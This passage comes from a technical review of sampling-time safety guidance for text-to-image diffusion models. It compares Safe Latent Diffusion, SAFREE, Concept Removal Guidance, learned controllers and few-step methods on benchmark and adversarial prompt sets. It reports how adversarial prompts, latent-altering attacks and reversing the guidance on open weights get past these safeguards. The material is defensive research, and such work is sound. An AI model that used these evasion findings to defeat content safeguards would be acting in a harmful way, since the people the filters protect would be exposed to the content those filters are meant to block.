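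Lexica's search matches the query against images, not prompts, so many of the prompts look harmless. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.22 between a prompt's toxicity and the share of inappropriate images it produced. A filter that looks for bad words in the prompt would therefore miss most of these cases, which is the best argument for acting during sampling instead.

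The selected prompts are far more likely than average to produce disturbing pictures, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The rates also do not cover adversarial prompts, which are written to defeat a safeguard and are a harder test.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, NudeNet or Q16, flagged it. They set NudeNet to flag only exposed genitals. Q16 covers a wider range of content and was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral.

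| Prompts | No method | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |

The maximum setting cut the unsafe rate by more than three quarters, to half the rate with a negative prompt. The medium setting did no better than the negative prompt. Medium is the default in the widely used version of the code, according to the documentation in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*. The default therefore requires a third network run for about the same protection as a negative prompt, though it probably changes the picture less. Hugging Face, which hosts the code, now marks it as deprecated and no longer tests it.

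Some of the flagged images were harmless. Schramowski and colleagues note that Q16 errs toward flagging images, and they put the classifiers' false positive rate at roughly the share of images flagged at the maximum setting. They assume that most of the images still flagged at that setting are false alarms. If they are right, the true unsafe rate there could be close to zero, but this test can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Having people check the flagged images would give a better estimate.

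Flag rates also vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For someone who tried 25 prompts, the researchers estimated that the worst one would have 96% of its images flagged without the method, 72% with the strong setting and 60% with the maximum setting. If flags fell at random on 9% of images, the worst of 25 prompts would have only about 30% of its ten images flagged, so the remaining flags cluster on certain prompts. Either the method keeps failing on those prompts or Q16 keeps flagging something harmless in their style. The second explanation would fit the researchers' view.

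### The cost in image quality

On ordinary captions, FID worsened from 14.43 without the method to 15.81 at the weak setting and 18.76 at the maximum setting, a 30% increase over the baseline. The fit between image and prompt hardly changed. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the method has no adverse effect on overall quality, a claim based on a study with human judges.

For that study, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of images generated from DrawBench, an existing set of test prompts. One image in each pair was made with the method and the other without it, and workers could prefer either or say they were indifferent. At the maximum setting, they rated the safer image at least as good in quality 63.6% of the time and at least as good at matching the prompt 60.6% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people slightly preferred the safer images.

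Those percentages alone do not show a preference, because they include ties. If the workers had been indifferent 27% of the time and had otherwise split evenly, the quality figure would also have been about 63.6%. The paper's appendix reports that workers moved from indecision towards the safer images as the guidance got stronger, and suggests this was because those images showed more cheerful things, such as happy pets. This would also help explain how FID could get worse while people remained satisfied, because a set of images can become less like real photographs overall without any one of them looking bad. The evidence suggests that the guidance makes images for ordinary prompts slightly worse, though perhaps not enough for most users to notice.

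### A later test with clearer prompts

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues criticised I2P for lacking human checks and for using prompts so unclear that whether they produce a harmful image often depends on chance. By their measure, only 32% of the images from I2P prompts were risky, against 74% for their own set of 6,432 prompts. They had rewritten those prompts to state the risky content plainly, then removed any that failed to produce it.

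They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the new prompts with several defences. A prompt counted as a failure if at least one of its two images was risky, which is stricter than measuring the share of all images that were risky.

| Prompts | No method | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 97.6% | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| Violence | 74.2% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| Disturbing content | 85.2% | 48.6% | 39.1% |
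| Illegal activities | 73.7% | 39.4% | 32.2% |

Safe Latent Diffusion beat the negative prompt on everything except pornography, where both nearly failed, possibly because almost no image satisfies both an openly pornographic prompt and the ban. That can't fully explain the result, because the method handled explicitly violent prompts well. On I2P, the method had looked much more dependable on sexual content than it was when users asked for such content directly.

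Some methods that change the model's weights did far better on pornography. The best of them, TRCE, reduced the rate to 3.2%, but it was weaker than Safe Latent Diffusion on illegal activities, with a rate of 40.1%.

### Should a model learn what harm looks like?

The same network generates the images and predicts the harmful content, so a network trained without violent images would have little basis for steering away from violence. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, since this would probably weaken the model's ability to recognise and suppress such material. GLIDE's trouble with the concept "person" is a failure of this sort.

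*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, makes the case at greater length. The team generated over 1.5 million images from I2P prompts with eleven models. They compared negative prompts with Semantic Guidance, a method closely related to Safe Latent Diffusion, which they tuned to about the strength of Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting. The table gives the unsafe rate on the sexual prompts for four of the models.

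| Model | Training data | No method | Negative prompt | Semantic Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | unfiltered | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | filtered for sexual content | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | filtered less strictly | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| MultiFusion | image generator of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 22% | 2% | 1% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate only from 29% to 23%, while guidance on the unfiltered model lowered it to 5%. Brack and colleagues conclude that instructing a model during sampling is more promising than relying on filtered data alone. They also point out that standards of what is inappropriate differ between cultures and change over time, which favours a list that an operator can edit. MultiFusion had the lowest rates of all eleven models. Its main difference from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a better text encoder, which suggests that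 how well a model encodes the instruction matters, as well as whether its training data included harmful content.

The same table gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim that filtering makes a model harder to steer. Guidance cut the rate of unsafe images to about a sixth of its original level on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 29% to 5%) and the filtered version 2.0 (from 23% to 4%). This is only a partial test, because version 2.0 could still draw sexual images and its developers had not filtered the data used to train its text encoder. A model trained without any sexual images might respond worse to guidance, though guidance would also be less necessary.

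Schramowski and colleagues' own results on version 2.0 favour using both. At the maximum setting, the rate on sexual prompts was 5% with the filtered model and 6% with the unfiltered one. Across all categories, the combination did no better (10% against 9%), which is unsurprising because the filter removed only sexual content. Differences of one percentage point also mean little when the classifiers are this prone to false alarms.

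The combination showed a clearer advantage in another test. The researchers requested pictures of a "body" from each of 50 countries, such as "japanese body", and counted how many showed nudity. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average was about 35%, but the figure for Japan was over 75%. The training data had a similar skew, as about 90 of the 100 images that best matched "japanese body" were explicit. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting reduced the average to 9.25% and Japan's figure to 12%, although countries that started with high rates still tended to have higher rates afterwards. Filtering alone reduced the average to 12%, and combining it with Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 6%. Schramowski and colleagues accept that guidance can't fully repair this kind of bias and that developers still need to curate the data.

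OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes removing violent and sexual images from the training data, even though the company ran the model on its own servers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to generate women. The company later loosened those filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual imagery.

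The argument for keeping harmful data is stronger when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can keep the guidance switched on and use the model's knowledge of harm mainly to avoid it. If the model's weights are open, anyone can draw on that knowledge by leaving the guidance out or, as Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge, by reversing it to produce mostly harmful images.

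## Conflict-aware and adaptive guidance: choosing direction and strength at each step

Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from one fixed list of harms, using the same settings for every request. Later methods adapt to the image as it forms, choosing at each step which harm to steer away from or how hard to steer. Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion versions from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not carry over to newer image generators.

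### When harms pull in different directions

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that a long list of harms can be much less safe than a short one. They ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, changing only the list of harms. The table gives the unsafe rates.

| Harms on the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
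| No method | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

With the full list, the method's default, nearly half of the sexual prompts still produced nudity, about 15 times the rate with the sexual words alone.

For example, suppose a latent had only two numbers, with (1, 0) as the direction towards sexual content and (−0.6, 0.8) as the direction towards hateful content. Steering away from hate then means moving along (0.6, −0.8), which is partly towards sexual content. Steering away from the average of the two harm directions, (0.2, 0.4), reduces the push against sexual content from 1 to 0.2. Safe Latent Diffusion seems to have a similar effect, although its text encoder blends the words before the network makes its prediction instead of averaging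 directions.

Xiang and colleagues measure how much of each harm's direction survives in the combined one. They project the combined direction g onto the direction gₖ for one category, then divide by the length of g. This simplifies to

retention = (g · gₖ) / (‖g‖ ‖gₖ‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A value of 1 means that they match, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that they oppose each other. On sexual prompts, retention was notably low for the sexual direction, and the values for all categories fluctuated from one timestep to the next. The measure can understate the loss, because a cosine ignores length. In the two-number example, retention for sexual content is 0.45, although the push against it has fallen to a fifth.

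The evidence that harms dilute each other is stronger than the evidence that suppressing one increases another. The hate list raised the unsafe rate on sexual prompts by 5.2 percentage points (26 of 500 prompts), which may be partly chance. With a more detailed list of hateful words, the increase was only 0.2 points. On Stable Diffusion 3, the hate list slightly lowered the rate, from 51.0% to 50.2%. Dilution was milder on that model but still occurred, with an unsafe rate of 18.2% with the full list and 7.8% with only the sexual words.

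### Steering away from one harm at a time

Xiang and colleagues propose Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, which keeps the seven categories separate. At every step, the sampler does the following:

1. It runs the network with no prompt, with the user's prompt, and once for each category of harm.
2. It subtracts the no-prompt prediction from each of the others, which gives one direction for the prompt and one for each harm.
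3. It computes the cosine between the prompt's direction and each harm's direction.
4. It applies Safe Latent Diffusion using only the harm with the highest cosine.

The chosen harm can change as the image develops. This method adapts only the direction of the guidance, and the strength still comes from Safe Latent Diffusion's fixed settings. If a prompt combines two harms, the sampler corrects for only one of them at each step.

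The paper's abstract reports a reduction in the harmful rate of "up to 15.4%", meaning percentage points. On T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts originally written to test video generators, the unsafe rate fell from 25.2% with ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion to 9.8%, a relative cut of 61%. The gains were smaller on three other sets, including I2P, where the rate fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions hardly changed. The I2P results also differ widely between categories:

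| I2P category | Unsafe rate with the new method | Relative reduction from Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.1% | 61.2% |
| Illegal activities | 6.9% | 26.7% |
| Self-harm | 6.4% | 19.0% |
| Hate | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Violence | 16.8% | 14.3% |
| Shocking images | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Harassment | 10.1% | 1.0% |

Xiang and colleagues suggest that the categories with large gains were those the combined list had diluted most, while the harassment direction was already close to the combined direction.

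Some of the reported gain depends on the wording of the original list. Replacing its words with synonyms improved ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 14.8% on T2VSafetyBench, while the new method scored 10.6% with the same synonyms. Better wording alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the 15.4-point improvement, with no extra computation. The new method is slower because each category requires another network run. With seven categories, the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds on an H100 processor.

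An alternative that uses less computation is to have a language model read the prompt once and choose the category. With GPT-4o, the unsafe rate on T2VSafetyBench was 12.3%, close to the step-by-step method's 9.8%. On another set, Unsafe Diffusion, it was 20.1%, worse than the 15.7% of ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues blame misclassified prompts and the inability to change the category once generation starts.

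### SAFREE: editing the prompt instead of the noise

SAFREE, a method from 2024, acts on the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that the text encoder produces from the words. It builds a "harmful subspace" from the embeddings of harmful phrases, meaning all the directions that combinations of those phrases can produce. If the prompt lies close to this subspace, SAFREE removes the part of the embedding that falls inside it:

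p_safe = (I − P) p

SAFREE removes the harmful part of a prompt's embedding p by computing (I − P)p, where P is the matrix that projects onto the harmful subspace and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the embedding were (3, 4) and the harmful subspace were the first coordinate axis, the result would be (0, 4). The diffusion model then samples using the edited embedding. SAFREE also adjusts how strongly the network attends to parts of the prompt during sampling.

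SAFREE takes little time and edits only prompts that look harmful. But Na and colleagues point out that it makes its edit independently of the diffusion model. *Decoupled Safety Control*, discussed below, notes that SAFREE analyses the prompt before generation and keeps the result fixed, so it can't respond if harmful content appears in the image later.

Longer lists of harms also weaken SAFREE. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, its unsafe rate on sexual prompts rose from 32.6% with sexual words alone to 63.0% with all seven categories, close to the unprotected model's 67.2%. Cancellation doesn't obviously explain this, since projecting out a larger subspace should remove everything a smaller one would. A longer list might instead change which words SAFREE judges harmful. Choosing a single category for SAFREE only lowered its unsafe rate on T2VSafetyBench from 41.5% to 37.5%. The prompt's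 embedding doesn't change during sampling, so in this version the choice of category can't change either.

### Dynamic Negative Guidance: pushing in proportion to the risk

The NOT operator in Composable Diffusion divides by the probability q that an image shows the unwanted concept, whereas true negation would multiply by 1 − q. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, start from the correct version:

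p(x | not h) ∝ p(x) · (1 − q), where q = p(h | x)

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

safe score = ∇ log p(x) − λ₀ · q/(1 − q) · [∇ log p(x | h) − ∇ log p(x)]

The bracket is the usual direction towards the harm, and λ₀ sets the overall strength. The new factor, q/(1 − q), is the odds that the image belongs to the forbidden class. It is 0.11 when q is 0.1, 1 when q is 0.5, and 9 when q is 0.9. The push therefore nearly disappears for harmless images, whereas ordinary negative guidance would still push them.

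A diffusion model doesn't supply q directly, so the sampler estimates it as it goes. It starts with a guess, such as 0.1. At each step, the network makes one prediction of the next noisy image with the forbidden concept, μₕ, and one without it, μ. The sampler then compares the image it actually reaches with both:

log q(new) = log q(old) − (‖x − μₕ‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the fresh noise at that step. If the image lands closer to the forbidden prediction, q rises. For example, if the squared distance is 4 to the forbidden prediction and 5 to the other, and σ² is 1, q rises from 0.1 to about 0.16. In practice, the sampler also rescales the difference, adds a small offset and clamps q between fixed limits. The push at each step uses the estimate from the previous step.

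Koulischer and colleagues tested this mainly on two standard small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs). They removed one class by combining a general model with a separate model trained only on that class. At settings that removed nearly all forbidden images, their method kept better image quality and a better balance among the remaining classes than negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion.

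Their test on Stable Diffusion 2 used only five prompts. For "English breakfast", both their method and a negative prompt could remove the egg. When the forbidden concept was an unrelated skyline, their method left the picture almost unchanged, while the negative prompt altered details such as a teacup. The researchers did not use an object detector to measure how reliably the unwanted items disappeared.

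### Concept Removal Guidance: a more stable estimate

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that when q is close to 1, a small error in q causes a large error in the push. The odds factor, q/(1 − q), is 49 at q = 0.98 and 99 at q = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 roughly doubles it. Implementations therefore need to clamp q.

With text prompts, the opposite problem also occurred, and the push was too weak because the estimate seldom got close to 1. This may be because "not nudity" isn't a single, well-defined kind of image in the way that "not the digit 7" is. Making the estimate more sensitive lowered the attack success rate on one set of adversarial prompts from 33.1% to 12.6%, but it also reduced image quality and sometimes caused blurring or saturated colours. Limiting the push made those images look better but let more attacks through.

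Their remedy is to measure the harm without converting it into a probability. At each step, the sampler computes

‖ε(x | c) − ε(x)‖² − ‖ε(x | c) − ε(x | h)‖²

This is large when the user's prompt c strongly affects the prediction and the prediction with c is close to the one for the harm h. In the element from earlier examples, the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the harm, which gives 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If the harm prediction were −0.1, the value would be 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. The sampler sums these values over all elements and averages the sums over the steps so far, with weights that depend on the noise level. It then adds a term that estimates how much of the concept the finished image will show. Choi and colleagues call the total "concept presence". On two sets of adversarial prompts, it correlated well with the scores of the nudity detector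 NudeNet.

If concept presence is below a threshold τ, the sampler does nothing. Otherwise, it finds the smallest change to the noise prediction that would bring the estimate down to the threshold. That change has an exact solution:

ε̂ = ε(x | c) − λ₀ · ω · Δ

ω = (presence − τ) / (k‖Δ‖²)

Here Δ is ε(x | h) − ε(x), the direction towards the harm, and k sets the weight of the forward-looking term. If τ is 30, k is 16 and ‖Δ‖² is 2, a presence of 46 gives ω = 0.5 and a presence of 62 gives ω = 1. The push grows linearly with presence and can't explode as the odds do. The researchers set λ₀ to 1.8 because this worked better, so in practice the method pushes further than the smallest sufficient change.

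They compared methods for preventing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, using several sets of adversarial prompts, three of which appear below. FID here compares each method's images with the unprotected model's, so it measures how much the method changes harmless images.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.59 |
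| SAFREE | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 55.79 |
| Negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance did best on two of these sets while changing harmless images the least. It took 4.80 seconds per image, compared with 3.20 for a negative prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, its attack success rates were 6.0%, 8.5% and 2.4%.

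The comparison somewhat favors Choi and colleagues' method, because they chose the words for their harm prompt by checking which ones matched images made from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, and then tested on the same two sets. When they used eight words suggested by a language model instead, the rate on MMA-Diffusion rose to 27.1%, worse than the 22.9% of Dynamic Negative Guidance. The rates on P4D and UnlearnAtk stayed near 5%, so most of the advantage does not depend on how they chose the words.

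The method can also handle two harms by applying one correction after the other. Guarding against violence as well as nudity raised the success rate of nudity attacks from 2.6% to 4.6% on P4D and from 16.4% to 20.5% on MMA-Diffusion. These increases are far smaller than the dilution Xiang and colleagues found, which suggests that separate corrections can avoid much of the conflict. Correcting for the second harm takes one more network run per step, which raised the time per image from 4.80 to 6.42 seconds, and FID worsened from 36.05 to 43.15.

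### Controllers that set timing and strength

Concept Removal Guidance uses one formula throughout. Three other methods from 2026 use more elaborate controllers. Two of these controllers learn their rules by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

*SafeGuide* (ICLR 2026) is based on the observation that harmful content emerges at different stages for different prompts. It uses a push whose strength follows a bell curve over the sampling steps, and a controller chooses when the push should peak and how strong it should be. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) is an add-on for Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE that decides at each step whether to correct the image further. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) train a small network that sets the strength of the push every four or five steps.

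| Method | What it observes | What it adjusts | Source of its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeGuide* | The prompt's meaning and the stage of generation | Timing and strength of one bell-shaped push | Reinforcement learning |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | The noise predictions at each step | Type, strength and duration of an extra correction | Fixed formulas and thresholds |
| Han and Lee | Statistics of the latent and predicted noise, an estimated unsafe score, and past actions | Strength of the push | Reinforcement learning |

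*SafeGuide* reports better results than earlier guidance methods and calls these results "robust safety guarantees". Experiments can only show how often a method failed on the prompts tested, so they can't establish a guarantee.

*Decoupled Safety Control* argues that earlier methods use one description of harm for too many jobs, including detecting the harm, correcting it and deciding when to stop. Its controller separately scores how well a possible correction matches the harm and how much it would interfere with the harmless part of the prompt. It then applies the full correction, applies it without the part that conflicts with the prompt, or leaves the underlying method unchanged. The extra correction starts to fade after 72% of the steps.

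On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 88.1% to 16.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60.1% to 16.7% for SAFREE. On Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered SAFREE's rate on Ring-A-Bell, another adversarial set, from 27.8% to 3.8%. Timing mattered a great deal, since the MMA-Diffusion rate was 49.2% with SAFREE's usual timing in place of the new rule. The whole controller added only about 0.16 seconds per image.

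Five doctoral students also rated the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had made them. They judged 13.1% of the images from the improved SAFREE unsafe, close to the automatic figure. On a broader set covering seven harms, the unsafe rate for SAFREE fell from 15.3% to 8.8% according to the automatic classifier, but only from 13.0% to 10.7% according to human raters. For Safe Latent Diffusion, human raters found the larger drop, from 18.3% to 11.9%, while the classifier's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.1%.

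Han and Lee also avoid the sign problem in Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold test. They correct an element when the prompt and the harm push it in the same direction, positive or negative, and the harm pushes it by at least 0.05. In the running example, the prompt pushes the element by 0.3 and the harm by 0.4, so the correction is based on the smaller value, 0.3. If all the signs were reversed, it would be based on −0.3.

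Their controller earns rewards for lowering the estimated unsafe score and for producing attractive final images that match the prompt. It loses reward for strong interventions and for moving far from the original image. They trained it on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions, then tested it on other prompts from the same sources and on adversarial versions of the unsafe ones. The table gives the unsafe rates.

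| Model and prompts | No method | SAFREE | Han and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, I2P | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 49% | 20% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, I2P | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, adversarial | 52% | 23% | 19% |

The learned controller only matched SAFREE on I2P prompts and did slightly better on adversarial ones. Its images generated from ordinary captions were somewhat closer to real photographs, with an FID of 15.76 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared with 17.12 for SAFREE. The controller was sensitive to its schedule. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, acting every six steps instead of every five raised the unsafe rate from 21% to 34%.

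The controller had a much larger advantage when Han and Lee switched a safe prompt for an unsafe one halfway through generation and also altered the latent. Its unsafe rate was 33%, compared with 68% for SAFREE, which had already edited the original prompt. But this attack requires access to the sampling loop, and an attacker with that access could switch the controller off.

### Does adaptivity remove the trade-off?

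Fixed guidance has to suit every prompt, so it tends to be too strong for harmless requests and too weak for determined attacks. An adaptive method can do better on both if it can tell them apart. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, add that guidance should be selective, acting only on the unsafe areas of an image, because a harmful prompt usually has harmless parts too.

Choi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether this removes the trade-off, because they varied the threshold of Concept Removal Guidance and kept everything else the same:

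| Setting | Attack success on MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 45 | 21.4% | 31.16 | 30.99 |
| Threshold 30 | 16.4% | 36.05 | 30.85 |
| Threshold 15 | 13.4% | 42.48 | 30.67 |
| Threshold 0 | 7.9% | 52.05 | 30.42 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 45.3% | 51.74 | 30.49 |

At a threshold of 0, the adaptive method changed harmless images about as much as the fixed negative prompt did, but it let through less than a fifth as many attacks. But each reduction in successful attacks came with greater changes to harmless images, so a developer still has to balance the two by choosing how much evidence of harm should trigger a correction. At any threshold, the method may wrongly correct a swimwear advertisement or a medical picture.

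*Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to treat guidance strength as an optimisation problem that depends on the timestep, the current sample and the class. The best schedule depends on what is optimised, so a safety developer using a learned controller would have to decide, when setting its reward, how much image quality to give up for a lower unsafe rate. Strong guidance also remains harmful even when a controller sets it well. *When Guidance Breaks* (Roy and Roy) gives a theoretical account of why excessive guidance makes sampling unstable and reduces variety.

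Adaptive methods also give attackers a new target, because a low harm estimate switches the protection off. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that subtle or adaptive prompts may still get past their method. Han and Lee tested their controller against attacks that altered the latent during sampling. The unsafe rate was 28% for an attack that did not account for the controller, 31% for one that also targeted the harm estimate, and 35% for one that accounted for the whole controller.

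## Few-step models: negative guidance with little time to act

Researchers developed most guidance methods on samplers that take 25 to 50 steps. Many newer open-weight models need one to eight steps, so a safety method has far fewer chances to correct an image.

### How models came to need so few steps

Each step requires at least one full run of the network, so going from 50 steps to 4 makes generation roughly twelve times faster. Flow matching, the training method behind Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, helps with this. It mixes the clean image x₀ and the noise ε along a straight line:

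xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network predicts the velocity, which is the average value of ε − x₀ given the noisy image. The resulting paths from noise to image are nearly straight, so a sampler can take long steps with little error. A variant called MeanFlow learns the average velocity over an interval, which allows even longer steps.

Developers also use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match in a few steps what a slower "teacher" produces in many. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo is a student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. As Guo and Du (2025) explain in *VSF*, these students normally run with classifier-free guidance switched off. This saves a network run per step but removes the usual place for a negative prompt.

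### Why extrapolation fails

Switching guidance back on doesn't work well. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the two predictions that guidance compares. Early in a run with many steps, both are blurry and similar, so their difference is a modest correction. But a few-step model's first prediction is already close to a finished picture, so predictions from two prompts can be very different.

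Suppose a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 in the picture for the user's prompt and 0.9 in the picture for the unwanted prompt. With a guidance scale of 2.8, the sampler computes 0.9 + 2.8 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −0.78, far below the valid range. Guo and Du tried this guidance scale on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four steps, asking for a Canadian winter landscape without a lake. The lake remained and the trees were badly oversaturated.

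*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) points out that many methods rely on small corrections that add up over many steps. With few steps, each correction is either too weak to remove the harm or strong enough to damage the image. Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting applies no guidance for the first 10 steps, so it would have no effect in a four-step sampler unless the schedule were rescaled.

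### Normalized Attention Guidance

Chen and colleagues apply the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers, where each part of the image draws information from the words of the prompt. Each layer computes one output with the user's prompt, Z⁺, and another with the negative prompt, Z⁻. The method then takes three steps:

1. It extrapolates away from the negative prompt: Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻).
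2. It adds up the absolute values in Z̃ for each part of the image. If the total is more than τ times that of Z⁺, it shrinks Z̃ to that limit.
3. It blends the result with the original: αZ̃ + (1 − α)Z⁺.

The default settings for FLUX are φ = 4, τ = 2.5 and α = 0.25. If Z⁺ is (1, 1) and Z⁻ is (0, 3), extrapolation gives (5, −7), whose total size is 12 compared with 2 for Z⁺. Shrinking it to a total size of 5 gives about (2.08, −2.92), and blending that with Z⁺ gives (1.27, 0.02). The second number, which was higher under the negative prompt, is now close to zero, and the output is no larger than Z⁺. With these settings, the output's total size can exceed that of Z⁺ by at most 37.5%. An earlier method, NASA, subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ without such a limit and produced broken images on FLUX Schnell even at low strength.

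Chen and colleagues tested models that take 1 to 25 steps. On the four-step FLUX Schnell, FID improved from 25.47 to 24.46 and the CLIP score from 31.4 to 32.0. But they used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry" for all these measurements, so the results show that the method can improve image quality but are only weak evidence about whether it removes harmful content. They mention content safety as a use but did not run a safety benchmark.

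The method added 87% to the time per step on FLUX, nearly as much as ordinary guidance, but only 22% on the older SDXL. Applying the method to only the first of FLUX Schnell's four steps reduced the extra time per image from 78% to 40% and gave almost the same scores, so the negative prompt seems to have most of its effect at the start.

### Value Sign Flip

In an attention layer, each word of the prompt has a "key", which determines how strongly each part of the image responds to it, and a "value", which is the information it contributes. Value Sign Flip puts both prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values. The output is

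Z = W · Z⁺ − α(1 − W) · Z⁻

where W is the share of attention that goes to the user's prompt. If part of the image gives the negative prompt 10% of its attention and α is 3.3, the method subtracts 0.33 times Z⁻. At 50%, it subtracts 1.65 times Z⁻. The strength therefore adapts to the image, as in the methods of the previous section, but separately for each region and layer. The keys have to keep their sign so that the negative prompt still matches the regions that contain the unwanted object. When Guo and Du reversed the whole embedding, there was almost no effect.

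In models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, image and text share one attention calculation, so the reversed values could also disturb the user's prompt. Guo and Du prevent this by adding a second copy of the negative prompt and allowing only image tokens to attend to the reversed copy.

The tests used 200 prompts written by OpenAI's o3 model, each asking for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. A vision-language model judged the images. All rows below except the last are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

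| Method | Unwanted part absent | Main object present | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, default | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, stronger | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28-step model | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

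Value Sign Flip clearly did best, and a small check with human labels also ranked it first. It took 3.00 seconds per image, against 2.14 without guidance and an estimated 4.28 with ordinary guidance. Even at the strong setting, the unwanted part remained in nearly half the images. The success rate was only 41.5% according to a second judge, which Guo and Du had trained to recognise missing parts. These prompts are deliberately hard, as are adversarial prompts, which also ask for what the safeguard is meant to remove. Guo and Du did not test harmful content.

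The method may also need much tuning for each model. On FLUX Schnell, Guo and Du first had to exaggerate the negative prompt's embedding. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports finding no satisfactory settings for either Value Sign Flip or NASA on the full 28-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

### Velocity editing

Choi and Yoon's method, VESFlow, replaces the negative prompt with a separate classifier that detects nudity or violence. At each step, the sampler does the following:

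1. It estimates the finished image from the predicted velocity v, using x̄ = xₜ − tv.
2. The classifier gives the probability g that this image is unsafe.
3. The sampler computes the gradient ∇g, the direction in which the image would become more unsafe.
4. It changes the velocity to v + λ · t/(1 − t) · ∇g/(1 − g), where λ sets the overall strength.

The velocity points from the image towards the noise, and the sampler moves the opposite way, so adding the unsafe direction to the velocity pushes the image away from that direction. The formula comes from applying Bayes' rule to the condition "safe", as in the first section. It is approximate because it applies the classifier to one average image instead of all the images that could still result.

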